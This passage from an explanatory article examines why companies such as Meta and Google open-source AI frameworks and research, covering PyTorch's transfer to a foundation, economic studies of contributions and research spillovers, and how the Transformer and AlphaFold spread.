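To run such code quickly or without Python, programmers still had to convert it into a graph, which caused much the same difficulties as TorchScript. But PyTorch's users could ignore TorchScript and keep their existing programs, while TensorFlow's users had to learn another recommended way of working after Google had already changed the standard way to define layers several times. By then, most of the published code also used PyTorch.

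JAX transforms ordinary mathematical functions into new ones. From a function the user writes, it can produce the gradient, a version that processes many examples at once (`vmap`), or a version that runs on several chips (`pmap`). Users can combine these transformations freely. JAX also had forward-mode automatic differentiation from early on. Forward mode follows the effect of a small change in the inputs through the program, while reverse mode works backwards from the loss.

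Combining forward and reverse mode is useful for second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. For example, the function w²b at w = 3 and b = 1 has derivatives 2wb = 6 with respect to w and w² = 9 with respect to b. JAX can find how these two derivatives change with w by computing them in reverse mode and then running forward mode through that calculation. The result is 2b = 2 and 2w = 6, so raising w by 0.01 raises the derivatives by about 0.02 and 0.06. For a network with a million weights, the full table of second derivatives would have a trillion entries. This method finds how the gradient changes when the weights move in one chosen direction, without building the table.

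The Gradient article claimed that such calculations could be orders of magnitude slower without forward mode. That estimate seems too high for a single direction, because a framework can apply reverse mode twice instead. PyTorch has since added forward mode and its own `vmap`.

JAX remains strong at Google, which said it trained its first Gemini models with JAX on its own AI chips, TPUs. Yue and Nagle name JAX as the only other framework that might match PyTorch and TensorFlow in economic importance.

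### What Meta gave up in 2022

Yue and Nagle use the term access rights for the freedoms that PyTorch's open-source licence gives everyone. Control rights are the power to decide how the technology develops, such as which chips the next version will support.

Before September 2022, Meta held the control rights almost alone. Anyone could propose a change, but only Meta employees could merge it. Meta's products run on the newest PyTorch code, and the public GitHub repository mirrors a copy inside the company. By Yue and Nagle's count, Meta employees made 71% of all commits (recorded sets of code changes) up to 2024, and other companies made 18%.

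Meta then transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation* lists the new foundation's founding board members as AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. More than 18,000 organisations had used PyTorch by then. The board would vote on business questions, while the existing maintainers stayed in charge of technical ones.

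The transfer changed control rights over PyTorch but not access rights, because the licence stayed the same. This makes it unusually useful for studying whether giving up control attracts other companies. When a company first opens a technology, it normally grants access and gives up some control at the same time, so nobody can tell which of the two attracts other companies.

### The hold-up problem

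Suppose a chip company could make PyTorch run well on its chips for $10 million and expects to earn $15 million in extra sales. The work has no other use. If Meta alone controls PyTorch, it might later drop support for those chips or redesign the code they rely on. If the chip company thinks the chance of that is 50%, it expects only $7.5 million back and doesn't invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It can discourage investment even if Meta has no such plans, because Meta cannot easily write a contract that covers every future technical decision.

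A company that builds an app with PyTorch has less to fear. It relies on the same commands as everyone else, which Meta is unlikely to remove, and the licence lets it keep using the current version. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that the transfer would increase contributions from chip makers more than from app developers and cloud providers.

### How other companies responded

To test this, Yue and Nagle collected the commits to PyTorch's public repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. These came from 4,138 people: 1,402 at Meta, 569 at other companies, 145 at universities and 2,022 with no known employer. Yue and Nagle identified employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. For each month, they recorded whether each person had made at least one commit.

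Yue and Nagle use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Before the transfer, the average contributor without a company employer was active in 3.6% of months, and afterwards in 4.4%. For contributors at outside companies, the figure rose from 11.2% to 15.0%. General trends should affect both groups, so they subtract the smaller rise from the larger, which leaves about 3.1 percentage points.

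They describe the companies' rise as 25.7%, but that figure divides the increase by the later level. Dividing by the earlier level, as is usual, gives about 35%. Either way, the estimate for the period after the transfer is not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The pattern is much clearer when Yue and Nagle separate chip makers from other companies. They also brought in TensorFlow, which Google continued to control. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after PyTorch's transfer, and the excitement might have led chip makers to work more on all AI software. In that case, their contributions to TensorFlow should have risen too. Yue and Nagle's estimates imply these rates of monthly activity:

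| Outside contributors | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, chip makers | 10.2% | 19.9% | +9.7 |
| PyTorch, other companies | 12.3% | 10.4% | −1.9 |
| TensorFlow, chip makers | 17.8% | 14.3% | −3.5 |
| TensorFlow, other companies | 9.5% | 4.2% | −5.3 |

The change for chip makers was 11.6 points more favourable than for other companies on PyTorch, but only 1.8 points more favourable on TensorFlow. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't easily explain this 9.8-point difference, which is statistically significant. Chip makers account for the whole rise in outside participation. In a similar comparison within PyTorch, Yue and Nagle put the chip makers' increase at 47.1%, again dividing by the later level. Measured against the earlier level, the chip makers' rate of activity roughly doubled.

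Chip makers don't seem to have increased their contributions to take over work that Meta had abandoned. Yue and Nagle divided the code into 158 areas and found that where Meta reduced its contributions, other companies tended to reduce theirs too. Board seats don't explain the increase either. Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and did not contribute more, while the increase was larger among chip makers without an original seat.

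Meta's activity rose from about 12.1% to 15.8% during the six months before the transfer, then dropped to 12.4%. Compared with contributors who had no company employer, Meta's staff became significantly less active if the comparison starts in April 2021, but not if it starts in April 2020. Meta also chose when to leave, perhaps because it already planned to spend less on PyTorch. Overall, PyTorch gained very few active contributors, far fewer than the publicity had suggested.

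The study doesn't fully establish how the transfer had its effect. Meta and the Linux Foundation had discussed it for more than two years, and some companies knew by spring 2022. Yue and Nagle therefore treat April to September 2022 as a separate transition period, but they can't tell exactly who knew. The transfer affected every PyTorch contributor, so there was no unaffected group within the project to compare them with. Nagle's research lab receives funding from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although neither had a role in the analysis.

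A more serious difficulty is that formal control changed less than the announcement implied. As of July 2024, Meta employees were still the only people who could merge changes. The Linux Foundation took technical control of only the main repository, but Google, which counts as a chip maker here, worked almost entirely in a separate one that connects PyTorch to its TPUs. When Yue and Nagle looked only at the main repository, the estimate fell from 9.8 points to 6.3 and was only weakly significant. Chip makers may have responded more to a public promise of neutrality than to any new legal power.

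NVIDIA also doesn't fit the simple prediction, because it contributed less after the transfer. Yue and Nagle suggest that it already had influence and little reason to fear losing support. Until March 2021, its GPUs were the only ones with full support in PyTorch. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. NVIDIA also made about half of the commits from the leading chip makers in their data, so it is not a minor exception. The hold-up problem remains the best explanation for the difference between chip makers and other companies, but the evidence is too thin to predict what another project would gain from a similar transfer.

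### Rivals working on the same code

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) combines commit records with interviews, because the records alone can't show how companies that compete for customers manage to work together. It covers PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers up to September 2022, while each was controlled by a single company. That company made roughly 80% to 90% of the commits. The paper's figure for Meta is 84%, higher than Yue and Nagle's 71%, probably because it covers only PyTorch's main repository and stops when Meta transferred the project.

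To map collaboration, Osborne and colleagues linked two companies whenever their employees changed the same file between one release and the next. Many outside companies had links with one another in PyTorch and TensorFlow, while most links in Transformers involved Hugging Face.

The interviews revealed three kinds of working relationship. In the strategic kind, chip makers regularly met in private with PyTorch's maintainers to discuss unreleased products and agree on priorities. A developer who had worked on PyTorch for one of these companies described constant competition between AMD and NVIDIA. If a bug in AMD's code slowed the team down, they would ask Meta to keep AMD's changes within AMD's own part of the code. Both companies still needed PyTorch to run well on their chips, and Meta wanted it to run well on all hardware.

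Meta contracted Quansight, a software consultancy, to help maintain PyTorch, and Quansight's developers worked so closely with Meta's that an observer might have taken them for one team. The remaining developers contributed informally, either to fix a bug they had run into at work or as a hobby, often without any instruction from their employer.

Private meetings made some public work hard to follow. One developer struggled to comment on chip makers' proposals because the proposals referred to confidential plans. Developers still considered Meta more welcoming than Google, which planned much of TensorFlow internally and said little about its long-term direction.

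Several developers also worried that a controlling company could change the licence. Hugging Face replaced the open-source licence of text-generation-inference, a program for running language models, with a more restrictive one. Some companies forked the program, meaning they copied the last open version and continued developing it themselves. One start-up stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects altogether. Forking protects access to existing code, but those who fork must maintain it. A foundation makes a licence change less likely because no company can decide on it alone.

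Osborne and colleagues emailed 350 contributors but interviewed only ten, none of whom were from the controlling companies when approached. The interviews show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are.

### The foundation in 2025 and 2026

The PyTorch Foundation began hosting projects other than PyTorch in May 2025, starting with vLLM and DeepSpeed, a library for training models across many GPUs. In September it added Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines. By February 2026 it had 33 member organisations (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). That month Mark Collier, a founder of the open-source cloud project OpenStack, became executive director, and his predecessor, Matt White, became chief technology officer.

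A project with so many users is expensive to maintain. Each proposed change to PyTorch triggers automated tests on many kinds of hardware. In the PyTorch Foundation's review of 2025 (PyTorch Foundation, 2026), Luca Antiga, one of the Torch7 volunteers and now chair of the foundation's technical council, said these tests cost more than $1.5 million a month. Meta and Amazon Web Services paid the largest shares, followed by NVIDIA, AMD and others. Two working groups are trying to divide the cost among more companies and cloud providers. Until they succeed, the main funders have influence beyond their votes, because the project would struggle if one of them stopped paying.

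Another working group helps chip makers support new hardware through code that they keep outside PyTorch. This could reduce the hold-up problem, since a chip maker wouldn't need PyTorch's maintainers to approve every change to its own code. The chip maker would still depend on them to keep the interfaces between that code and PyTorch reasonably stable.

By the time of its October 2026 conference, the foundation also hosted Helion, a language for writing GPU code, and Safetensors, a file format for weights. PyTorch itself had absorbed ExecuTorch, which runs models on phones and other devices. The conference had more than 3,500 attendees, according to PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026).

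### The costs of a common tool

A common framework makes some ideas much easier to try than others. PyTorch does most of its arithmetic with kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular kind of chip. Engineers at NVIDIA and elsewhere have spent years making the kernels for common operations fast. A researcher whose idea needs an unusual operation must either build it from standard ones, which may run slowly, or write GPU code.

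Capsule networks are a well-known example. A unit in an ordinary network passes on a single number, while a capsule passes on a group of numbers that might describe the position and angle of a nose in a photograph. This requires many small matrix multiplications, arranged in a way that standard kernels handle badly. The Gradient reported in 2019 that existing GPU versions ran about a hundred times slower than the best possible version. The same year, Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard used capsule networks to argue that machine learning software had become stuck in a rut.

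In 2020, Sara Hooker, then also at Google, called the wider problem the "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks won it because GPUs happened to suit them.

Nobody can count the ideas that researchers gave up too early, so the size of this loss is unknown. Capsule networks might have fallen short even with perfect kernels. Closer competition between PyTorch and TensorFlow would probably not have helped much, since both relied on the same NVIDIA libraries. Tools such as `torch.compile`, Triton and Helion have since made it easier to get fast code for a new operation. But they produce code for chips that people already own, so an idea that needs a very different kind of chip remains hard to test.

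Shared software also spreads security problems. PyTorch depends on many smaller packages, which an installer downloads automatically. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software, giving it the same name as one of these packages. For several days, some people who installed a daily test version of PyTorch received the attacker's package, which collected private data from their computers. The stable releases were unaffected. If the attacker had reached those, the same method could have exposed universities, start-ups and large companies at once.

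Public code lets more people look for such weaknesses, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks every package. The foundation now has a security working group for these threats. In April 2026 it also added Safetensors, which addresses a related danger. Many older PyTorch files store weights in a general Python format that can run hidden commands when opened. A Safetensors file holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

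## Why companies give research and tools away

Meta's employees wrote most of PyTorch, and Meta still pays one of the largest shares of its testing costs, yet Google and Amazon can use it for free. A company can patent a product or keep its design secret, but when it publishes research, anyone can build on it, including competitors who contributed nothing. Economists have wondered since at least 1990 why profit-seeking companies do such research. Facebook's AI lab is a useful case because its founder explained his reasons often and in detail.

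### How Facebook set up its lab

On 9 December 2013 Facebook announced an AI centre in partnership with New York University and named LeCun, a professor there, to run it, according to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013). The lab became known as Facebook AI Research, or FAIR. LeCun, who hadn't been looking for a job, recalled in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science that he told Facebook he wouldn't leave the university or New York, and suggested other people. Facebook eventually accepted both conditions, so LeCun kept his students and a part-time post at NYU, and the New York lab was just up the street from the university.

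LeCun had earlier headed a research department at AT&T and had firm views on how to organise a lab. According to Utile News Today's *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018), he told Zuckerberg that the lab should practise open research, and Zuckerberg replied that openness was in the company's DNA. In Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, LeCun remembered Zuckerberg offering him almost complete freedom and expecting the best AI lab in the world in return. LeCun's model was Bell Labs, where he had once worked. The idea, which LeCun and Manyika discuss in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), was to hire the best people, point them in a good direction and leave them alone.

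By FAIR's fifth anniversary, Facebook listed labs in eight cities, including Menlo Park and Tel Aviv. TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that FAIR published almost all of its work and released most of its code, datasets and tools. Besides PyTorch, the releases included FAISS, which finds similar images, texts or videos in a large collection, and fastText, which turns words into lists of numbers that partly capture their meaning. In its review of 2018, Facebook (2019) said it had published models and datasets with many of its papers.

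### Hiring scientists who want to publish

LeCun told TNW that scientists value their influence on other scientists above all, so the best ones won't join a company that forbids them to talk about their work. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a motive to say this, but economists have found the same preference elsewhere.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had more than one job offer. The sample contained 166 offers to 66 people, and 123 of the offers had enough detail for the salary comparison. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, jobs with permission to publish paid about 25% less. The difference almost disappeared across all the offers, because the strongest candidates tend to get both better pay and more freedom.

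This estimate depends on at most about a dozen offers that forbade publication, since more than nine in ten allowed it. When Stern left out university jobs, the difference shrank and was only marginally significant. AI researchers in 2013 may also have felt differently from biologists in the 1990s. Still, Stern's result is consistent with LeCun's experience.

Letting researchers publish probably helped Facebook more with recruiting than with saving on salaries. Few people in 2013 knew how to build large neural networks, and many of them had university posts. If Google let its researchers publish and Facebook didn't, Facebook would have had to pay much more or settle for people Google didn't want.

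### Judging research and learning from outsiders

Publication also helped managers judge research. LeCun points out that an idea may take twenty years to reach a product, if it ever does, so product sales don't show whether a scientist is doing well. Managers can instead look at how outsiders receive the work. In LeCun and Manyika, he mentions conference awards, citations of a preprint, and stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they want to follow. He imagines a package that has ten thousand stars and is used by the whole industry but not by the company that wrote it.

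LeCun also thinks that researchers use better methods when they expect peer review. He had seen ideas rise through the management of company labs and look amazing because nobody had challenged them. But outside reception is an imperfect guide, because a fashionable paper can collect hundreds of citations without being useful to Facebook, and a lab that rewards citations will get more such papers.

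Publishing may also help a company learn from others. Economists call the ability to recognise and apply outside discoveries "absorptive capacity". It requires scientists who understand the latest work, and other scientists talk more freely to people who share something in return. PyTorch's developers, for instance, learned from Chainer's developers partly through friendship, which would have been harder had they worked in secret.

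Stern also considered the explanation that open research makes a company more inventive. If it does, the company might share the extra profit with its scientists, and jobs with permission to publish would then pay more. They paid less, so the biologists' wish to publish must have outweighed any bonus. But the companies could still have become more inventive and kept the extra profit.

### Outside improvements and a common standard

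In 2021 Facebook announced that it was moving all its AI systems to PyTorch, so its engineers would no longer have to maintain Caffe2 as well. By then more than 1,700 PyTorch models were running in Facebook's products, and 93% of its new training models for analysing content used PyTorch, according to Facebook (2021).

Facebook would have saved the cost of a second framework even if it had kept PyTorch private. Releasing it also brought in the outside contributors whom Yue and Nagle studied. These contributors gave Meta a lot of free help, making more than a quarter of the commits, although Meta's staff had to review their work.

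The benefit of a common standard is harder to measure and may be larger. Lin Qiao, then an engineering director at Facebook, said the company gained from "speaking the same AI language across the industry". If rewriting an outside method for a private framework takes an engineer two weeks, and the company wants to try 200 such methods a year, a common framework would save 400 weeks of work, or about eight engineers' time. New employees also arrive knowing the tool.

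Setting the standard gives a company some influence over other people's research, which TNW lists among Facebook's motives. Researchers tend to try what their framework makes easy. If Facebook's engineers need PyTorch to support a new kind of recommendation network, adding that support will also help outsiders who want to improve such networks.

### Making complements cheap

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out computing power, and free AI software can increase their sales because the two products are complements, meaning that people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. Suppose a customer will spend at most $100 on a project that needs both a framework and time on rented chips. The company renting out the chips can charge no more than $70 if the framework costs $30, but up to $100 if the framework is free.

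Meta makes most of its money from advertising in its apps. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to invest in research, because its business did not rely on selling access to models. A company that sells access gives away its main product when it publishes the weights, but for Meta the model was a component of its apps, which would benefit if outsiders made it better or cheaper to run.

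LeCun had made a similar case in 2020. He argued that FAIR's inventions were valuable to Facebook because it could put them into services that billions of people already used, and a rival with the same code would still lack those services. He also thought Facebook was never more than a few months ahead of Google in any technique. In 2014, FAIR posted a paper on memory networks, which can look up stored facts to answer questions, and the London lab DeepMind posted a paper on a very similar idea three days later. If FAIR had kept its paper secret, it would have lost the credit and protected almost no technical lead.

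### How investors value open-source releases

Emery, Lim and Ye (2024), in *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation*, estimated what releases are worth to the companies that make them. They studied 29,543 code repositories that listed US companies had made public on GitHub between 2015 and 2023. They measured how each company's share price moved, relative to the market, over the three days from the release, and estimated what percentage change was due to the release. They multiplied that percentage by the company's market value and divided by the number of repositories it had released that day. The estimated value averaged $842,849 per repository and totaled nearly $25 billion. AI repositories had the highest average value.

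These dollar figures deserve little weight. The method assumes that every release has a positive value, so even a fall in the share price yields an estimated gain. Share prices rose by an average of 0.12%, but Emery and colleagues attribute an average rise of 0.27% to the releases.

The dollar amounts also look far too small for the formula. The median credited gain is 0.14%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $1.4 billion, or $140 million per repository if it released ten that day. Amazon and Microsoft, which account for almost two-thirds of the $25 billion, were worth about $1 trillion or more for several of these years. Yet the median repository in the sample is credited with $562,022.

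Comparisons between repositories are more useful, because they hold even if every value is off by the same factor. Repositories with higher estimated values later attracted more stars. Emery and colleagues repeated this test 500 times with random release dates from the same year, and the estimated link was never close to the one found with the real dates. This suggests that investors notice something about these releases.

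Emery and colleagues also used a language model to score how strongly each repository complemented its owner's commercial products. Strong complements were worth 17.5% less than stand-alone projects, which counts against the idea that companies release software mainly to sell something else. But half of the repositories had ten stars or fewer, so the result may not apply to PyTorch or Llama. A company might also reasonably release a less valuable tool because it helps sell its products, while keeping a more valuable one closed.

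Repositories under copyleft licences, which require people who build on the code to open at least part of their own, were worth about 10.5% more than those under permissive licences. Companies with more market power also had more valuable repositories. These companies may keep more of the benefit, or they may be more willing to share good work because fewer competitors can exploit it.

### What competitors gain

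A spillover is a benefit that one organisation's research brings to others that did not pay for it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer measured the effects of spillovers to competitors in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020; published in the American Economic Review in 2021). They collected about 800,000 papers by 3,807 listed US companies from 1980 to 2015 and searched the companies' patents for citations of those papers.

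A battery maker that cites its own paper in a patent has probably used its own research. If another company's patent cites the paper, the knowledge has spilled over to that company. Arora and colleagues give these outside citations more weight when the two companies sell similar products, so a citation from a rival battery maker counts for much more than one from a drug company.

Companies published less after competitors made more use of their research. A 10% rise in citations by competitors was associated with about 0.7% fewer papers two years later, while a 10% rise in the company's own citations of its research was associated with about 0.7% more. Stock-market investors also valued companies more highly when the companies' own patents drew on their research, and less highly when competitors' patents did.

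A booming field could distort this comparison, because it leads everyone to publish and patent more. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in tax credits for research, which make inventing cheaper for some competitors whether or not the field is booming. The estimated fall in papers then roughly doubled, to 1.4%. They still don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

They also calculated that a company needs 0.63 extra citations from its own patents to offset the value it loses through one citation by a competitor. That figure should be about 0.5, because they rounded the loss from 0.0077 up to 0.01 before dividing. A similar calculation for the number of papers gives 0.64. By either measure, a company that uses its own research a good deal can make up for some leakage.

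A company can't easily keep other companies from using its research by choosing what to publish, because the research that helps it most is also the research they are most likely to use. Papers that a company's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for the company's other papers.

The results also weaken reputation as an explanation. If companies published mainly to impress investors, customers or regulators, citations by competitors would be good advertising and should raise the share price, but the results did not show this. The results do fit the idea that companies learn from open research, because a company was worth more when its competitors published more and less when they patented more. Each company would therefore like its competitors to be more open than it is.

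In 1990 companies' patents cited their own research about as often as competitors' research, but by 2015 they cited competitors' research twice as often as their own, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why companies have shifted spending from research to product development. Facebook and Google were expanding open AI research in the last few years of this period. The sample includes only manufacturers, so it presumably excludes both companies, and software ideas often spread without appearing in a patent. Facebook may also have gained much more from openness than the average manufacturer.

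### When it pays to release

These motives suggest that a company should release research or a tool if the gains from hiring, outside improvements and setting a standard exceed the value it gives competitors. Gains from hiring include reputation, gains from outside improvements include contact with outside scientists, and gains from setting a standard include higher sales of complements. This rule covers only the company's own profit, not what universities gain from a free tool or what the public might lose if someone misuses it.

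The following numbers are invented. They could stand for millions of dollars.

| | General framework | Training recipe for a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from hiring | 4 | 4 |
| Gain from outside improvements | 6 | 2 |
| Gain from setting a standard | 5 | 1 |
| Total gains | 15 | 7 |
| Value handed to competitors | 3 | 20 |
| Result | +12: release | −13: keep secret |

A framework such as PyTorch is useful to thousands of people who don't compete with the company that releases it, and many of them will report bugs or add features. Competitors gain little because they already have their own frameworks. Publishing the recipe for training a leading model brings in little outside help, because almost nobody except the company's closest competitors can afford to follow it in full, and it saves those competitors years of expensive trial and error.

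The same company can therefore sincerely support open software and still keep its best methods secret. LeCun and Manyika make a similar distinction. LeCun argues that publication is most useful for basic research, while work closer to a product depends on details of the company's own systems, which are hard to put in a paper. AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, publishes research and contributes open-source tools while developing products to license, as Becher explains in *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* (2026).

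Whether the company should publish can change when its business changes. If it doesn't sell access to models, competitors' use of its recipe may cost it only 5 instead of 20. The gains of 7 then exceed the loss, so it should publish. This was Zuckerberg's position in 2024. If the company later starts charging for access, the loss rises again and it should keep the same recipe secret.

A company has more reason to publish its work once a competitor has released something almost as good. Secrecy then protects much less, and developers may adopt the competitor's model as their standard. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg argued that the United States should respond to foreign open models by making its own the best in the world, rather than by restricting access to foreign ones. Because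 capable Chinese models were already free to download, Meta had less to lose and more to gain from a release. But Zuckerberg was also asking Washington to remove obstacles for American open models, so the announcement may have been partly political.

The job market can determine whether a company should publish an ordinary paper. Suppose publishing a paper would bring gains of 7, of which 4 come from hiring, and a loss of 5. The company should publish it. If all the other leading labs stop publishing, scientists who want to publish have nowhere better to go, and the hiring gain might fall to 1. Total gains are then 4, less than the loss, and the company should keep the paper secret. One lab's decision to stop publishing can therefore reduce how much the next lab would lose by stopping too.

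Even a framework can be worth keeping closed. If its owner begins selling chips, and customers buy them mainly because the framework runs best on them, an open version would help other chip makers catch up. If that raised the loss from release from 3 to 18, it would outweigh the gains of 15.

Companies have to estimate all this in advance, and they can't take back a release that turns out badly. Suppose the gains are 15 but the loss is equally likely to be 3 or 25. Releasing immediately is worth 15 − 14 = 1 on average. If the company can find out the true loss by waiting a year, it will release only if the loss is 3, which gives it an even chance of gaining 12, or 6 on average. Waiting is then better unless the delay causes a loss of more than 5. Delaying a framework could easily do that, because users may settle on another one in the meantime. TensorFlow was already public when Facebook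 began work on PyTorch, and each month of delay would have given researchers more TensorFlow code to build on.

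## How one lab's paper becomes the whole field's method

What a company releases determines who can build on its research and how much they have to redo first. Google published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, along with the code that trained it. In 2021 its sister company DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but in 2024 it at first withheld both for AlphaFold 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, but not the training data. Outsiders adopted all of these methods, but the less a company released, the fewer outsiders could use its method right away.

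### How the Transformer works

In 2017 the leading translation programs were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a GPU can't work on the whole sentence at once. In a 50-word sentence, information from the first word also has to pass through 49 steps to reach the last, which makes links between distant words hard to learn.

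Many of these networks already used attention, a way of combining information from any words in a sentence however far apart they are. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. For every word, their network computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what to look for in other words, the key is what queries are compared with, and the value is the information to pass on. The network then calculates

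Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of words, which is high when a query and a key match well. Softmax turns each word's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Multiplying by V gives each word a new list of numbers, an average of all the values according to those shares.

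To translate "The cat chased the ball until it burst" into German, the network has to link "it" to the right noun, because the pronoun is *er* for the ball and *sie* for the cat. Suppose each key has four entries and, ignoring the other words, the query for "it" scores 4 against "ball", 2 against "cat" and 0 against "until". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The new numbers for "it" therefore come mostly from "ball".

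Dividing the scores by √d_k keeps training stable. With 64 entries per key, as in the Transformer, scores typically differ by about 8. Without the division, softmax would give one word nearly 3,000 times the share of another, and the gradient would almost vanish. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces that ratio to about 2.7.

The Transformer runs eight such calculations side by side, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also adds numbers that encode each word's position. The GPU can process all the pairs of words at once, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so 50 words make 2,500 pairs and 100 words make 10,000.

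### From translation to GPT and BERT

Vaswani and colleagues trained on public data that other groups also used, including 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Their larger Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.36 and needed more than three times as much computation. The larger Transformer trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, and a smaller version took 12 hours.

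"Attention Is All You Need" gave the sizes of the layers, the formula for the step size and most other settings, and linked to the training code in Google's tensor2tensor library. The researchers also changed one part of the model at a time and reported the results. For example, using one attention calculation instead of eight lowered the translation score by 0.9 BLEU points, while a different way of encoding positions made almost no difference. A university group with eight GPUs could repeat the main experiment in a week and knew which parts it could safely change.

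Nobody knew how much else the design could do. Besides translation, Vaswani and colleagues had tested it only on parsing the grammar of English sentences, where it did well with little tuning. They planned to try it on images, audio and video.

OpenAI found a more important use for the Transformer within a year. Its first GPT model, published in June 2018, kept only the half of the network that produces text. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books, then fine-tuned it for particular tasks. The Transformer paper described the network but not this training method, which OpenAI developed from other research and its own experiments.

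Google's researchers then built on GPT. In *BERT*, published that October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pointed out that GPT and similar models did not use the words on both sides of a position together throughout the network. They used the half of the Transformer that GPT had left out and trained it to fill in hidden words from the text before and after. BERT set records on eleven language tasks. On GLUE, a collection that includes several of them, it scored 80.5%, 7.7 points above the previous best. In sixteen months the idea had gone from Google to OpenAI and back, and each lab had improved it.

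Google also released BERT's weights, so people who could never have trained the model began using it. Training the larger version had taken four days on 64 of Google's own AI chips. Anyone who downloaded the model could add one output layer and fine-tune it for a new task in a few hours on a single GPU. Google had written BERT in TensorFlow, but within weeks Hugging Face converted it to PyTorch, and that conversion grew into the Transformers library.

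*An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) describes the Transformer as the best approach for many mainstream language tasks and lists versions for generating images and answering questions. Nearly all large language models still use attention in some form. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses a variant that takes fewer resources to run. OpenAI did not release the weights of its later GPT models, and some at Google came to regret having published so much, but by then anyone could use the Transformer design.

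### AlphaFold 2 with code and weights

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take years. After decades of effort, measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

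*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, by Jumper, Evans and colleagues, described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* on 15 July 2021. At the same time, DeepMind released the weights and the code for running the program. A week later, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues published predictions for almost all human proteins, though they were confident about only 58% of the amino acids. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put the predictions in a free database, which has since grown to more than 214 million structures.

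Most biologists needed only the database, but programmers could do more because they had the network itself. Almost immediately, they found that simple changes to the input made AlphaFold 2 predict how two proteins fit together, though DeepMind had designed it for single proteins. DeepMind's researchers cite this discovery in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), along with several later methods that outsiders based on AlphaFold 2. They also cite AlphaFold-Multimer, a version that DeepMind trained specifically for protein complexes.

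Outsiders couldn't easily train such a version, because DeepMind had not released the training code. They also couldn't test how the network's accuracy depended on its data. A group led by academics eventually wrote the missing code, reconstructed the training set and trained a network from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2. They released all of it as OpenFold.

### AlphaFold 3 without them

AlphaFold 3 appeared in Nature on 8 May 2024. It predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. The network starts with atoms in random positions and repeatedly removes some of the randomness until a structure remains. Abramson and colleagues tested it on 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules. They counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule's atoms were on average within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their measured positions.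 AlphaFold 3 did much better than established programs, including some that were given the protein's measured shape.

This time DeepMind released neither code nor weights. It provided detailed pseudocode for the algorithm, which describes a program's steps but cannot be run, and a free website for non-commercial use. Each researcher could submit a limited number of structures a day, which was enough for some projects. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, for example, got its predictions for a set of redesigned proteins within minutes, under a limit of 30 a day. But nobody outside DeepMind could modify the network, run it on thousands of candidate drugs or see why it failed.

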